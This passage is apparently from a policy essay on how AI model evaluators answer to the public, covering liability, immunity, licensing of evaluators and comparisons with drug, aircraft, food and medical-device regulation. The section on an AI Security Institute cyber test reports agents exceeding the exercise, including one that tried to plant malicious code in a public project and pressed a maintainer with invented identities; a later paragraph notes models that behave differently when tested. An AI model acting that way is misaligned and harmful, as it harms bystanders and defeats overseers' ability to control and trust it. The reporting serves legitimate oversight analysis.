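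A commercial index also has customers who can leave, but most people who see its rankings in the news aren't customers. If the index gave coding twice the weight of medicine, a hospital could complain but couldn't require the publisher to explain why.

Only the state institute answers to elected politicians. Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that the UK's institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In the British system that Bovens describes, officials answer to a minister, the minister to Parliament, and members of Parliament to voters. The questions tend to become more general at each step. A parliamentary committee with limited time will probably ask about the budget before automatic markers.

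A developer's testers answer to the people who want to release the model. Under the White House accord, a board committee will also receive their reports, which helps if management tries to hide bad results. Some state laws let regulators fine the company, but the testers' jobs still depend on their employer, as OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers showed.

### Should evaluators answer to the public?

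The argument that evaluators have an accountability problem has four premises:

1. Evaluators' choices affect the public.
2. Some of those choices are value judgements.
3. People who make value judgements for the public should answer to it.
4. Evaluators do not answer to it.

If Astra does harm, people will have reason to question SecureBio as well as OpenAI, even though SecureBio only advised and OpenAI decided to release it. An evaluator's advice can be decisive when the person deciding has little else to go on, and some laws now give that advice legal effect. Connecticut's pilot programme lets approved evaluators certify AI systems. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that certification would help companies in court, though it would not shield them completely. Someone injured by a certified system would therefore face a stronger defence because of a test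 in which she had no say. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

Evaluators make a value judgement when they choose which harms to test for, even if they report only probabilities, as Richard Jeffrey proposed for scientists. The draft Great American AI Act would also have auditors assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a commentary on the draft, "acceptable" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. An auditor might have to weigh a promising cancer drug against a small chance of an epidemic, and no test can determine how much each is worth.

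Scientists and journalists also influence the public, and few people want them to answer to a government for what they study or report. But their work is usually easier to contest than an evaluator's. A second laboratory can repeat an experiment, and a second reporter can interview the same witnesses, while an evaluator with special access to an unreleased model may be the only outsider who ever sees it in that state. Journalists also answer to the courts if they libel someone.

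The comparison does show why "the public" shouldn't mean only the politicians in power. A government that wanted a favoured company's model on the market could punish an evaluator for criticising it. Bovens lists other bodies that can hold someone to account, including courts, inspectors, professional tribunals and citizens' groups. An evaluator could answer to a professional tribunal for careless work without answering to a minister for unwelcome results.

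The best objection to the fourth premise is that evaluators already face pressure from rivals and from the need to protect their reputations. Epoch AI apologised over FrontierMath, and LM Arena changed its rules after the dispute over Llama 4, though nobody ordered them to. Bovens counts damage to public image as a consequence, so these cases come close to meeting his definition of accountability. The premise is also false as a claim about all evaluators, because state institutes answer to the public through ministers.

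But critics can do little to check a confidential test. Users could challenge Llama 4's rank because they could try the public model themselves, while nobody outside a company can rerun a private evaluation of a model it hasn't released. An evaluator may also care most about its reputation among developers, who decide whether to invite it back. The argument is therefore strongest for private evaluators whose access others can't match or whose findings carry legal weight, and weak for a student who publishes a benchmark that everyone is free to ignore.

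### When the test itself does harm

Evaluators do more than advise when a test affects bystanders. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was comparing two simulated computer networks on which it tests how well AI agents can hack. It carried out 122 runs across seven models. To see the models' full ability, staff gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

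In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the exercise and took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

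Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 percent). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are weak evidence of how often agents would do this elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI had also mistakenly made some runs harder with a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Agents also broke out of the exercise in some runs where they had the correct instructions, so the faulty prompt does not fully explain the behavior.

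AISI accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. No one had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the evaluation. The behaviour began on July 25. General security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped the runs within an hour.

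Accidents similar to OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in have happened elsewhere. According to a report summarised by TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases of Claude reaching organisations' live systems. A configuration mistake had left open a route to the internet. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

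AISI did much of what accountability requires. It published an account within about ten days, contacted GitHub (which hosted the software project) and other affected parties, and announced tighter controls. Parliament can question the minister about all of this, but the project's maintainer may live outside Britain and have no vote there. AISI also planned an independent review by METR, which can criticise it in public but can't impose a penalty. At the time of the report, AISI and METR were still working out the scope, so AISI was helping to decide what its reviewer would examine.

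Bovens also describes *the problem of many hands*, in which outsiders struggle to tell who should answer for a failure that many people contributed to. Anthropic trained Mythos 5, while AISI removed the filters, opened the internet connection and gave the agent a faulty prompt. TechFeed reported that Anthropic later acknowledged faults in security and in its models' behaviour, including a tendency to act harmfully while pursuing a narrow goal. A forum would need to question both organisations to learn much about both how Anthropic trained the model and how AISI set up the test.

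### Suing over a careless finding

If an evaluator carelessly passes a dangerous model, people the model harms may want to sue the evaluator. In a typical negligence case, they would have to show that the evaluator owed them a duty of care, that its work fell below a reasonable standard, and that its carelessness caused their loss.

Courts have long hesitated to let third parties sue over a careless report. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that accountants who negligently certified a company's accounts were not liable for negligence to a lender that relied on them. Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that a single mistake could otherwise expose accountants to almost unlimited claims. Courts may be more willing to allow a suit when someone is physically injured. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*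 after she slipped in shoes that carried the magazine's seal of approval. Neither case settles how a court would treat an AI evaluator, but an evaluator that invites the public to trust its certificate looks more like the magazine than the accountants.

Without an agreed standard for the work, a victim would find it difficult to prove that an evaluator was careless. An evaluator that had four days for a job that often needs 20 could say that it did what it could and disclosed the limit. Causation may be even harder to prove, because if the company was free to ignore the evaluator, the victim would have to show that an accurate warning would have changed what the company did. An evaluator with no power over a release is therefore less exposed to lawsuits.

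*Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, concluded from public comments that auditors were among those who needed more clarity about how existing law applies to AI.

### Protecting people who test in good faith

Evaluators can also get into legal trouble just for testing. A researcher who tries to break a model's safeguards without an invitation may violate the company's terms of use, and the company could close her account or sue her. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found that none of seven leading developers' policies fully protected outside researchers. It proposed that developers adopt *safe harbours*, promises not to punish people for testing in good faith.

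Security researchers already have some legal protection, but it may not cover someone who looks for racial bias or toxic answers. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council made this point at an October 2024 workshop, according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024). Geiger also said that real examples of research discouraged by legal fears would help the case for new protections. Such examples are hard to collect because researchers rarely publish anything about projects they give up.

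A developer's safe harbour can bind only that developer. Anthropic could promise not to sue AISI for testing Claude, but it could not waive the rights of GitHub or of a software maintainer who had never agreed to take part. Testers can also be careless while acting in good faith. AISI's staff were trying to make AI safer, but they exposed strangers to a risk they had not thought through. A sensible law would protect testers from retaliation by the company whose model they test, but still let bystanders claim compensation for any harm.

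### Immunity under the draft Great American AI Act

The draft Great American AI Act would protect evaluators from legal claims as well as retaliation. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it for comment on June 4, 2026 (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). It would require large developers to hire licensed evaluators. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan states that these evaluators would be "immune from claims of loss from an AI model they have audited".

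Kalkar and colleagues describe an exception for wilful misconduct, under which an evaluator could be sued for deliberately hiding the 12 faulty questions but not for overlooking them through carelessness.

Victims could still try to sue the developer. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the draft preserves existing remedies such as product liability claims. By contrast, an early version of California's SB 813 would have given developers immunity for harms caused by an AI model that an approved private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Many victims would then have had nobody to sue.

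The best argument for immunity is that evaluators are small and the possible harms are enormous. A $1 billion claim would be about 14 times what METR raised in commitments over six months in 2026. A cautious evaluator facing that risk might refuse to test the most dangerous models, or answer "insufficient evidence" every time. The developer earns the profits and decides whether to release the model, so it seems fair for the developer to bear the losses.

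The argument against immunity is that it weakens an evaluator's financial incentive to be careful. Suppose an extra round of testing costs $200,000 and lowers the chance of missing a danger by one percentage point, and a miss would do $1 billion of harm. The extra round then prevents $10 million of harm on average. An evaluator liable for the whole harm would run it, but an immune one would save $200,000 by skipping it.

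Liability alone would not solve this problem, because an evaluator cannot lose more than it owns. If the evaluator in the example owned $10 million, skipping the tests would add only $100,000 to its expected losses, so it would still save money. Compulsory insurance of $50 million would raise the added expected loss to $500,000. The insurer would bear most of this loss, so it would have a reason to charge less to evaluators that did the extra tests. LawAI also favours compulsory insurance, as an alternative to certification by organisations that developers choose and pay.

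Under the draft, evaluators would answer mainly to a regulator instead of the courts. CAISI, the federal testing centre, could revoke an evaluator's licence if it materially lost its independence, used obsolete methods or broke the rules. CAISI could also order new audits to check earlier findings, as Future of Privacy Forum noted. These are real consequences, but they depend on officials noticing the failure. It is unclear from the summary whether an evaluator could lose its licence for one careless mistake, and revoking the licence would not compensate anyone.

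The summary of the immunity mentions claims of loss "from an AI model", which might not cover a developer's claim for sales lost after a mistaken warning. If it doesn't, an evaluator could face a lawsuit for being too harsh but not for being too lenient, and developers already have other ways to punish harshness. Kalkar and colleagues describe a broader immunity from suit, which would avoid that imbalance but still protect careless work. A better clause would protect honest, documented warnings from developers' lawsuits and keep evaluators liable, up to an insured limit, for dangers they carelessly missed.

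## How other industries divide testing from licensing

An evaluator bears less responsibility if it only reports how dangerous a model is and someone else decides whether to release it. Regulators of food, medicines, aircraft and medical devices have divided testing from licensing in several ways, some of them for decades.

### Assessing a risk and accepting it

Regulators use the term *risk assessment* for working out what harm something could do and how likely it is. *Risk management* is deciding what to do about it, which also involves costs, benefits and politics. In the virus example, biologists who estimate that the model would double a beginner's chance of success have assessed a risk. A company that still releases the model, because it expects the model to help thousands of medical researchers, has accepted that risk.

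Someone who wants a particular decision may distort the finding to fit it. If the company has announced a release date, and the manager responsible for meeting it also supervises the biologists, they may deal with the 12 faulty questions in whichever way avoids a delay. An evaluator that wants to keep its client may do the same.

Even when testers report their findings honestly, someone still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. American law once required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to protect people from hazardous air pollutants with an "ample margin of safety", without defining the phrase. According to the National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), the agency decided after a 1987 court ruling that it would generally accept an extra lifetime cancer risk of about 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, and would try to keep the risk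 below 1 in a million for as many people as possible.

Suppose toxicologists find that a factory's fumes add a 1 in 20,000 risk of cancer, which is within the EPA's limit. If a million people were exposed to that degree, about 50 would get cancer because of the factory. Toxicologists can estimate the number of cases, but their science can't show whether the factory's benefits justify them.

### The 1983 report and its revisions

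Around 1980, some politicians and companies wanted to take risk assessment away from the American agencies that regulated chemicals. Representative William Wampler proposed a council of 15 full-time scientists whose findings would bind the agencies. The American Industrial Health Council, an industry group, preferred a part-time panel whose findings the agencies could rebut. Congress asked for a study of such ideas, and a National Research Council committee of scientists, lawyers and other experts wrote *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), often called the Red Book.

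The committee recommended "a clear conceptual distinction" between assessing risks and choosing what to do about them (recommendations available from the National Academies Press). It agreed with supporters of separation that mixing the two does damage. It warned that if people merely believe economic or political aims have influenced an assessment, the assessment can lose credibility and the decision can lose legitimacy. But it advised against moving risk assessment to an organisation outside the regulatory agencies.

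Some of the committee's reasons were practical. Assessors need to know which options regulators are considering, and regulators need to ask how uncertain the results are. The committee had seen worse communication and delays where the two worked in different organisations. Critics also feared that agencies without their own scientists would no longer understand the assessments they received, although the committee had not observed this.

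The National Research Council committee's deeper objection to separation was that risk assessment is not pure science. If a chemical causes tumours in rats at high doses, someone has to choose a method for estimating what it does to people at low doses. When the evidence supports several methods, the choice depends partly on how cautious the assessor wants to be. The committee argued that separation would just move such choices to another organisation, which "would then have to become politically accountable". The virologists' marking guide for half-right answers involves the same kind of choice.

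The committee acknowledged that its evidence on how agencies are organised was limited. It found no clear sign that separation reduced the influence of policy on assessments, but it reviewed only four agencies, which differed in their laws, staff and history, so it could easily have missed a real effect. The experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat is much stronger evidence that an assessor's position can change its findings, though it tested who chose, paid and checked the auditors, not whether they worked for the regulator.

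One of the committee's examples shows how separating evaluation from licensing can disappoint. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once asked a board of three independent scientists to judge the sweetener aspartame. The parties argued over who should sit on the board, and the process took more than a year. The board concluded that the FDA should not approve aspartame, but the head of the agency rejected its advice.

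Instead of separation, the committee wanted agencies to publish a written assessment before each important decision and have independent scientists review it. The review should happen before an agency announced its plans, because officials listen less to criticism afterwards. The agency could disagree with the reviewers but would have to answer them. The committee also wanted general guidelines on how to fill gaps in the evidence, so that nobody could choose a method to suit a particular case.

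Later reports kept the distinction but warned against applying it too strictly. In the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993), D. Warner North, a member of the 1983 committee, said it could be argued that practice had gone too far in separating the two activities. The 1994 report said the earlier advice had found physical separation "inadvisable". This slightly overstates the original advice, which rejected a separate organisation but left agencies free to put their assessors in a separate office.

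*Science and Decisions*, a 2009 revision published by the National Academies Press, recommended that officials and assessors work together earlier. Some assessments had taken more than ten years, and many did not provide the information officials needed. The revision advised identifying the options first and then designing an assessment to compare them. For an AI model, the options might be a full release, a release to a few hundred vetted users, or a three-month delay. An evaluator who knew these options would test how well the vetting worked as well as what the model could do. The 2009 committee still insisted that officials' preferences must not inappropriately influence the results.

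### Five arrangements

| Job | European food safety | US drugs | US aircraft | European medical devices | US accident investigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the test | EU law and expert guidance | The company, under FDA rules | The regulator sets requirements; the manufacturer proposes tests | EU law and standards; the manufacturer plans its studies | The investigators |
| Running it | Companies supply studies; public scientists assess them | The company; the FDA analyses the data | The manufacturer; its own staff check many results for the regulator | The manufacturer; a private body reviews the evidence | The investigators, with technical help from companies |
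| Setting the threshold | EU lawmakers and the Commission | Congress in general terms; the FDA in each case | The regulator | EU law in general terms; the private body in each case | None |
| Settling disputes | The Commission and EU courts | Senior FDA officials, then courts | The regulator, then courts | The private body, national authorities and courts | The investigators' board |
| Deciding what follows | The Commission and member states | The FDA | The regulator | The private body certifies; national authorities can remove a device | Regulators, lawmakers and companies |
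| Checking the evaluators | A management board, Parliament and auditors | Congress and an inspector general | Congress and an inspector general; the regulator checks the manufacturer's staff | National authorities, with EU experts | Congress |

In all four licensing systems, the company does much of the testing itself. The systems differ more in who examines the company's evidence and who can refuse permission.

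### European food: one body advises, others decide

The EU created the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) in 2002, after the "mad cow disease" crisis had damaged trust in officials responsible for both public health and the beef trade. EFSA assesses risks, but the European Commission, the member states and the European Parliament make the decisions, an arrangement close to what the American committee had advised against. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) requires them to take account of EFSA's opinions and of "other factors legitimate to the matter", which can include economic or ethical concerns.

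EFSA's *Risk Assessment Vs Risk Management* gives the example of neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. EFSA assessed the danger some of them posed to bees, and the decision-makers then suspended certain uses.

According to EFSA's *Glyphosate*, the agency's review of the weedkiller found no "critical areas of concern" but left some data gaps for the Commission and member states to consider. Renewing or rejecting the approval required the votes of at least 55 percent of member states, representing 65 percent of the EU's population. Two votes, on October 13 and November 16, 2023, produced no such majority either way, EUbusiness reported. Germany, France and Italy were among those that abstained, according to Food Safety News' *EU Commission to renew glyphosate approval after vote deadlock* (2023). The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, with conditions. Member states could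 still restrict glyphosate products on their own territory, according to an official statement reproduced by the University of Reading.

The political deadlock did not change EFSA's finding, which is a point in favour of separating testing from licensing. But several elected governments avoided taking a position and left the Commission to decide, which shows that politicians may not take responsibility for a decision even when it is given to them.

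The glyphosate dispute also shows that assessors can disagree because they are answering different questions, so whoever chooses the question influences the answer. In 2015, the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. That agency assesses whether a substance can cause cancer, while EFSA assesses whether it is likely to do so at the doses people encounter.

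### US drugs: one agency assesses and decides

An American drug company designs and pays for its own trials. It sends the plan to the FDA, which can stop the trial before any patient takes the drug. The company later submits its data, which FDA scientists analyse themselves before the agency decides whether to approve the drug. One agency therefore both assesses the risk and decides whether to accept it, the kind of arrangement the 1983 committee was willing to leave in place.

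Drug companies have paid fees towards the FDA's drug reviews since 1992. Kalkar and colleagues take this as a model for AI, in which developers would pay for verification without choosing the evaluator or influencing the result. A drug company can't take its application to a more lenient FDA, and it doesn't get its money back if the agency rejects the drug. The FDA therefore doesn't face the pressure that credit rating agencies faced from issuers who could go to another agency.

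The fees came with deadlines, though, which create a different pressure. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed their data.

In November 2020, the FDA asked 11 outside advisers about aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. None voted that the evidence showed it worked. The FDA approved it the following June because it reduced a protein in the brain, and the agency thought this reduction was reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Three advisers resigned. The advisers could not stop the approval, but because their vote was public, everyone could see that the agency had gone against their advice. This is a good reason to publish reviews, as the 1983 committee recommended.

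### US aircraft: the manufacturer's staff act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. Under a system the FAA introduced in 2005, a company selects some of its own employees to confirm, on the FAA's behalf, that its designs meet the rules. Boeing had about 1,500 such employees at the time of the 737 MAX inquiries, and the FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff.

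Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both planes had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

A US House of Representatives committee reported in September 2020 that, in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within about 4 seconds. At least four of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency.

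The FAA's understanding of the software was also out of date. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers told the Transportation Department's inspector general they had not known about it.

In 2016, Boeing surveyed the employees authorised to check its work on the government's behalf. Of those who replied, 39 percent said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey doesn't show that pressure caused the errors in MCAS.

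The House committee also found that FAA managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own engineers in disputes over other safety features, so delegation was not the whole problem. Having government engineers do more of the checking will not help much if their managers defer to the manufacturer. An expert panel appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that delegation was generally sound and that the FAA could not do without it.

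In December 2020, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, but under stricter rules. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act on its behalf, and companies face penalties for interfering with them. The agency must review assumptions about how pilots will respond before delegating decisions on certain critical design features. Manufacturers must also disclose more about systems like MCAS.

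In February 2024, an expert panel created by the same law reported that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them. The company still influenced the pay of the employees who acted for the FAA, and it still decided whom to lay off first.

Embedded AI evaluators have an advantage here because the developer doesn't employ them, but they still depend on what the developer's employees know and are willing to say. A report on a worrying test from 2012 can help protect people only if it reaches the person who can refuse permission.

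### European medical devices: private bodies certify

In the EU, manufacturers generally can't legally sell riskier medical devices without a certificate from a *notified body*, which is usually a private company that a national authority has approved. The manufacturer chooses the body and pays it. Unlike EFSA, which only advises, a notified body can block the sale of a device by refusing to certify it.

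The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm. PIP had secretly filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010, when they inspected the factory after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. At least 300,000 women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013.

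TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to a 2017 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants inspected. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and that PIP had deceived it.

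The Court of Justice held that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if they saw evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. The court left compensation to national law, and national courts disagreed. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, while French appeal courts found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

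No one has shown that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. An inspector not paid by PIP could also have missed the fraud if it announced every visit and examined only paperwork. The case is therefore stronger evidence about inspection methods than about the effects of payment. Similarly, an AI evaluator that tests only the version a company submits, on a date the company knows, can't tell whether the company sells the same version to the public.

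The EU tightened its rules for medical devices in 2013 and replaced them with a new regulation that took effect in 2021. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of their devices. National authorities and EU experts jointly examine the notified bodies. A manufacturer may not apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose earlier applications, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient body. But manufacturers still choose and pay their notified bodies.

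Stricter supervision also reduced capacity. About 80 notified bodies operated before the reforms, but only about 20 had approval under the new regulation when it took effect, and manufacturers faced long queues. In 2023, the EU postponed some of the regulation's deadlines to as late as 2028 so that hospitals would not run out of devices. A government that set high standards for AI evaluators could face a similar problem, since the field has only a few dozen organisations.

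### US accidents: investigators without regulatory power

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and many serious accidents in other forms of transport. Congress removed it from the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department, which includes the Federal Aviation Administration. The board can compel witnesses and companies to provide evidence. It determines the probable cause and recommends changes, but it can't order anyone to adopt them. The transportation secretary must reply to recommendations addressed to the department within 90 days.

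The board depends on company expertise, as AI evaluators do. It lets an aircraft's manufacturer help gather the facts, because the company knows the aircraft best, but excludes it from the analysis. Lawyers and insurers may not join the fact-finding. Courts may not admit the board's conclusions as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which keeps the search for causes separate from the dispute over who should pay.

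In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. The NTSB established that four bolts had been missing, but only the FAA could ground similar planes and limit Boeing's production. Some NTSB recommendations take decades to carry out. After a train collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board began urging railways to install systems that stop a train automatically. Congress did not require them until 2008, after a crash in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in 2020.

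Like the NTSB, METR could not make OpenAI change anything after the Hugging Face break-in. But a body with the NTSB's legal powers could have demanded evidence on the subjects that METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A tablet sold today contains the same drug that patients took in trials ten years ago, but AI developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit's conclusions can therefore become misleading within days or weeks. Kalkar and colleagues would limit a finding to the version and uses of a system that the evaluator examined, and require a new review after an update.

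Other industries have some experience with products that change. The FDA lets makers of medical devices that contain AI seek advance approval for planned changes, so they don't have to file a new application for each one. The FAA certified the 737 MAX as an amended version of an aircraft it had first approved in 1967, which spared Boeing from some newer requirements. That case shows the danger of treating a product with important new features as an update. AI regulators would have to decide how much a model can change before its old test results no longer count.

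AI evaluators also lack settled methods. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that any failure that could destroy the plane is extremely improbable, which engineers usually take to mean about one failure in a billion flight hours. They can estimate that rate from how often individual parts fail. The 737 MAX shows that such an estimate can depend on a bad assumption about how pilots would react, but the engineers at least agreed on what they were trying to calculate. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate the chance that a frontier model will help start an epidemic.

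Some models can also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors test an aircraft wing. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, whose diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, and investigators could look for it in the code, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model has learned to behave differently in tests.

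In 1983, a National Research Council committee's main conclusion was that the basic difficulty in risk assessment was a lack of scientific knowledge, which no reorganisation would cure. This applies well to AI, because even a perfectly independent evaluator would still have to use today's tests.

AI is more like other industries in expertise than it first seems. AI companies know the most about their models, and the FAA relied on Boeing because Boeing's engineers knew more about the aircraft. But the FDA has thousands of staff and can require a company to hand over its data, while METR is far smaller and has to negotiate for access.

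The most important difference is legal. Companies need some form of permission, which can be refused, before they can sell food additives, drugs, aircraft or medical devices. The United States has no general licence for releasing an AI model, although some uses, such as diagnosing patients, may require approval from the FDA. The EU doesn't license general-purpose models before release either, but the Commission can order a company to withdraw a model.

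Separating assessment from decision has a different effect in American AI than in European pesticide regulation. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advises on weedkillers and leaves the decision to public authorities, which don't sell them, while American AI evaluators that only advise leave it to the company that wants to release the model.

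## Proposals to license evaluators and to keep release decisions apart

A government can license AI models, the companies that develop them or the people who test them. If it licensed models, as it licenses drugs, the company in the virus example would need official permission before each release. If it licensed developers, as it licenses banks, the company could release what it liked until it lost its licence. In May 2023, Sam Altman made a similar proposal to a US Senate subcommittee, for an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale. A licence for evaluators only settles who may test models, so the company could receive a score of 51 percent from a licensed tester, one point above its own threshold, and still release the model.

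Most of the American laws and bills on independent verification concern evaluators, and they leave the release to the developer.

### From regulatory markets to verification organisations

In 2019, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield, a law professor, proposed *regulatory markets* for AI. A government would choose the outcome it wanted, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the outcome.

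Under this scheme, legislators have to agree on an acceptable accident rate but not on how to test a car's software. That saves them a lot of work if they can measure the outcome. A transport department can count crashes per million miles within months, but a government can't wait for epidemics to find out which private regulators are failing. For catastrophic risks, it would have to judge the regulators' methods, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to make unnecessary. Companies would also have a reason to choose a lenient regulator, as bond issuers did with credit rating agencies.

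Fathom, Andrew Freedman's policy nonprofit, has promoted a more modest version, the independent verification organisation (IVO), which assesses AI systems but doesn't regulate their developers. Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). In California, a bill's sponsor is the outside group that brings the idea to a legislator and campaigns for it. Fathom is funded by philanthropists and takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies, according to Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*

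SB 813 started out close to the regulatory market but lost most of its force over successive drafts, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). One draft would have had the state's attorney general approve private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for three years at a time. These organizations would have certified AI models against requirements they wrote themselves, and could have withdrawn the certificate later. A developer with a certified model would have had a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, which a court would accept unless the injured person proved otherwise.

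By July 2026, the bill had assigned the writing of the standards to a public commission instead of these organisations. Its seven members would have included one who represented workers and one from civil society, and both might have had a vote on which harms to count. The final law has no certificates, no presumption and no commission. A state agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and it consults labour and consumer groups for advice "as appropriate".

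### Five laws and bills

| Law or bill | Who approves evaluators | Who must undergo an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, enacted September 2026 | Government Operations Agency | Nobody |
| Connecticut HB 5222, enacted May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, which may select up to five | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted July 2026 | Nobody | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, yearly from 2028 |
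| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 2026 | Mainly CAISI, the federal testing centre | Large frontier developers, twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department | Very large frontier developers, twice a year |

California will approve evaluators, called IVOs, but developers will not have to use them. A developer could hire an IVO for the audit that Illinois requires, but Illinois does not require auditors to be approved.

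#### California

SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for IVOs. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires applicants to submit the benchmarks and methods they plan to use. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO for conflicts of interest, poor records, false statements or lapses in cybersecurity. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

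Under the law, no company has to hire an IVO to develop or release a model. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls it a voluntary framework. The main incentive to take part is legal. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That is fairer to victims than presuming that an audited company took care, but it gives companies less reason to volunteer. A company that expects a bad result can choose not to be audited.

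AB 1405 regulates a wider group. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only auditors on a public register may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state. Auditors register by supplying information and paying a fee, whereas an IVO has to demonstrate expertise. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have made them wait 12 months before joining the company, but legislators dropped that rule.

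The register may not include many of the evaluators that matter most for frontier models. SB 813, which the governor signed the same day, defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, METR could probably measure a model's time horizon without registering, because no state law requires a particular time horizon.

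#### Connecticut, Virginia and Ohio

Connecticut's pilot programme, which would give certified companies some help in court, is also voluntary. Kalkar and colleagues report that Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether IVOs would be useful. A bill in Ohio would let each IVO choose which risks to assess, while in Connecticut the state chooses. Ohio's approach would suit an evaluator with one speciality, but a company could then pick an evaluator that doesn't test for the danger its model poses.

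#### Illinois

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a competent auditor whose staff or contractors include people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. It also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, but its definitions don't cover that term. If Accenture audited Anthropic, someone would have to decide whether a joint business that sells Claude counts as a financial interest.

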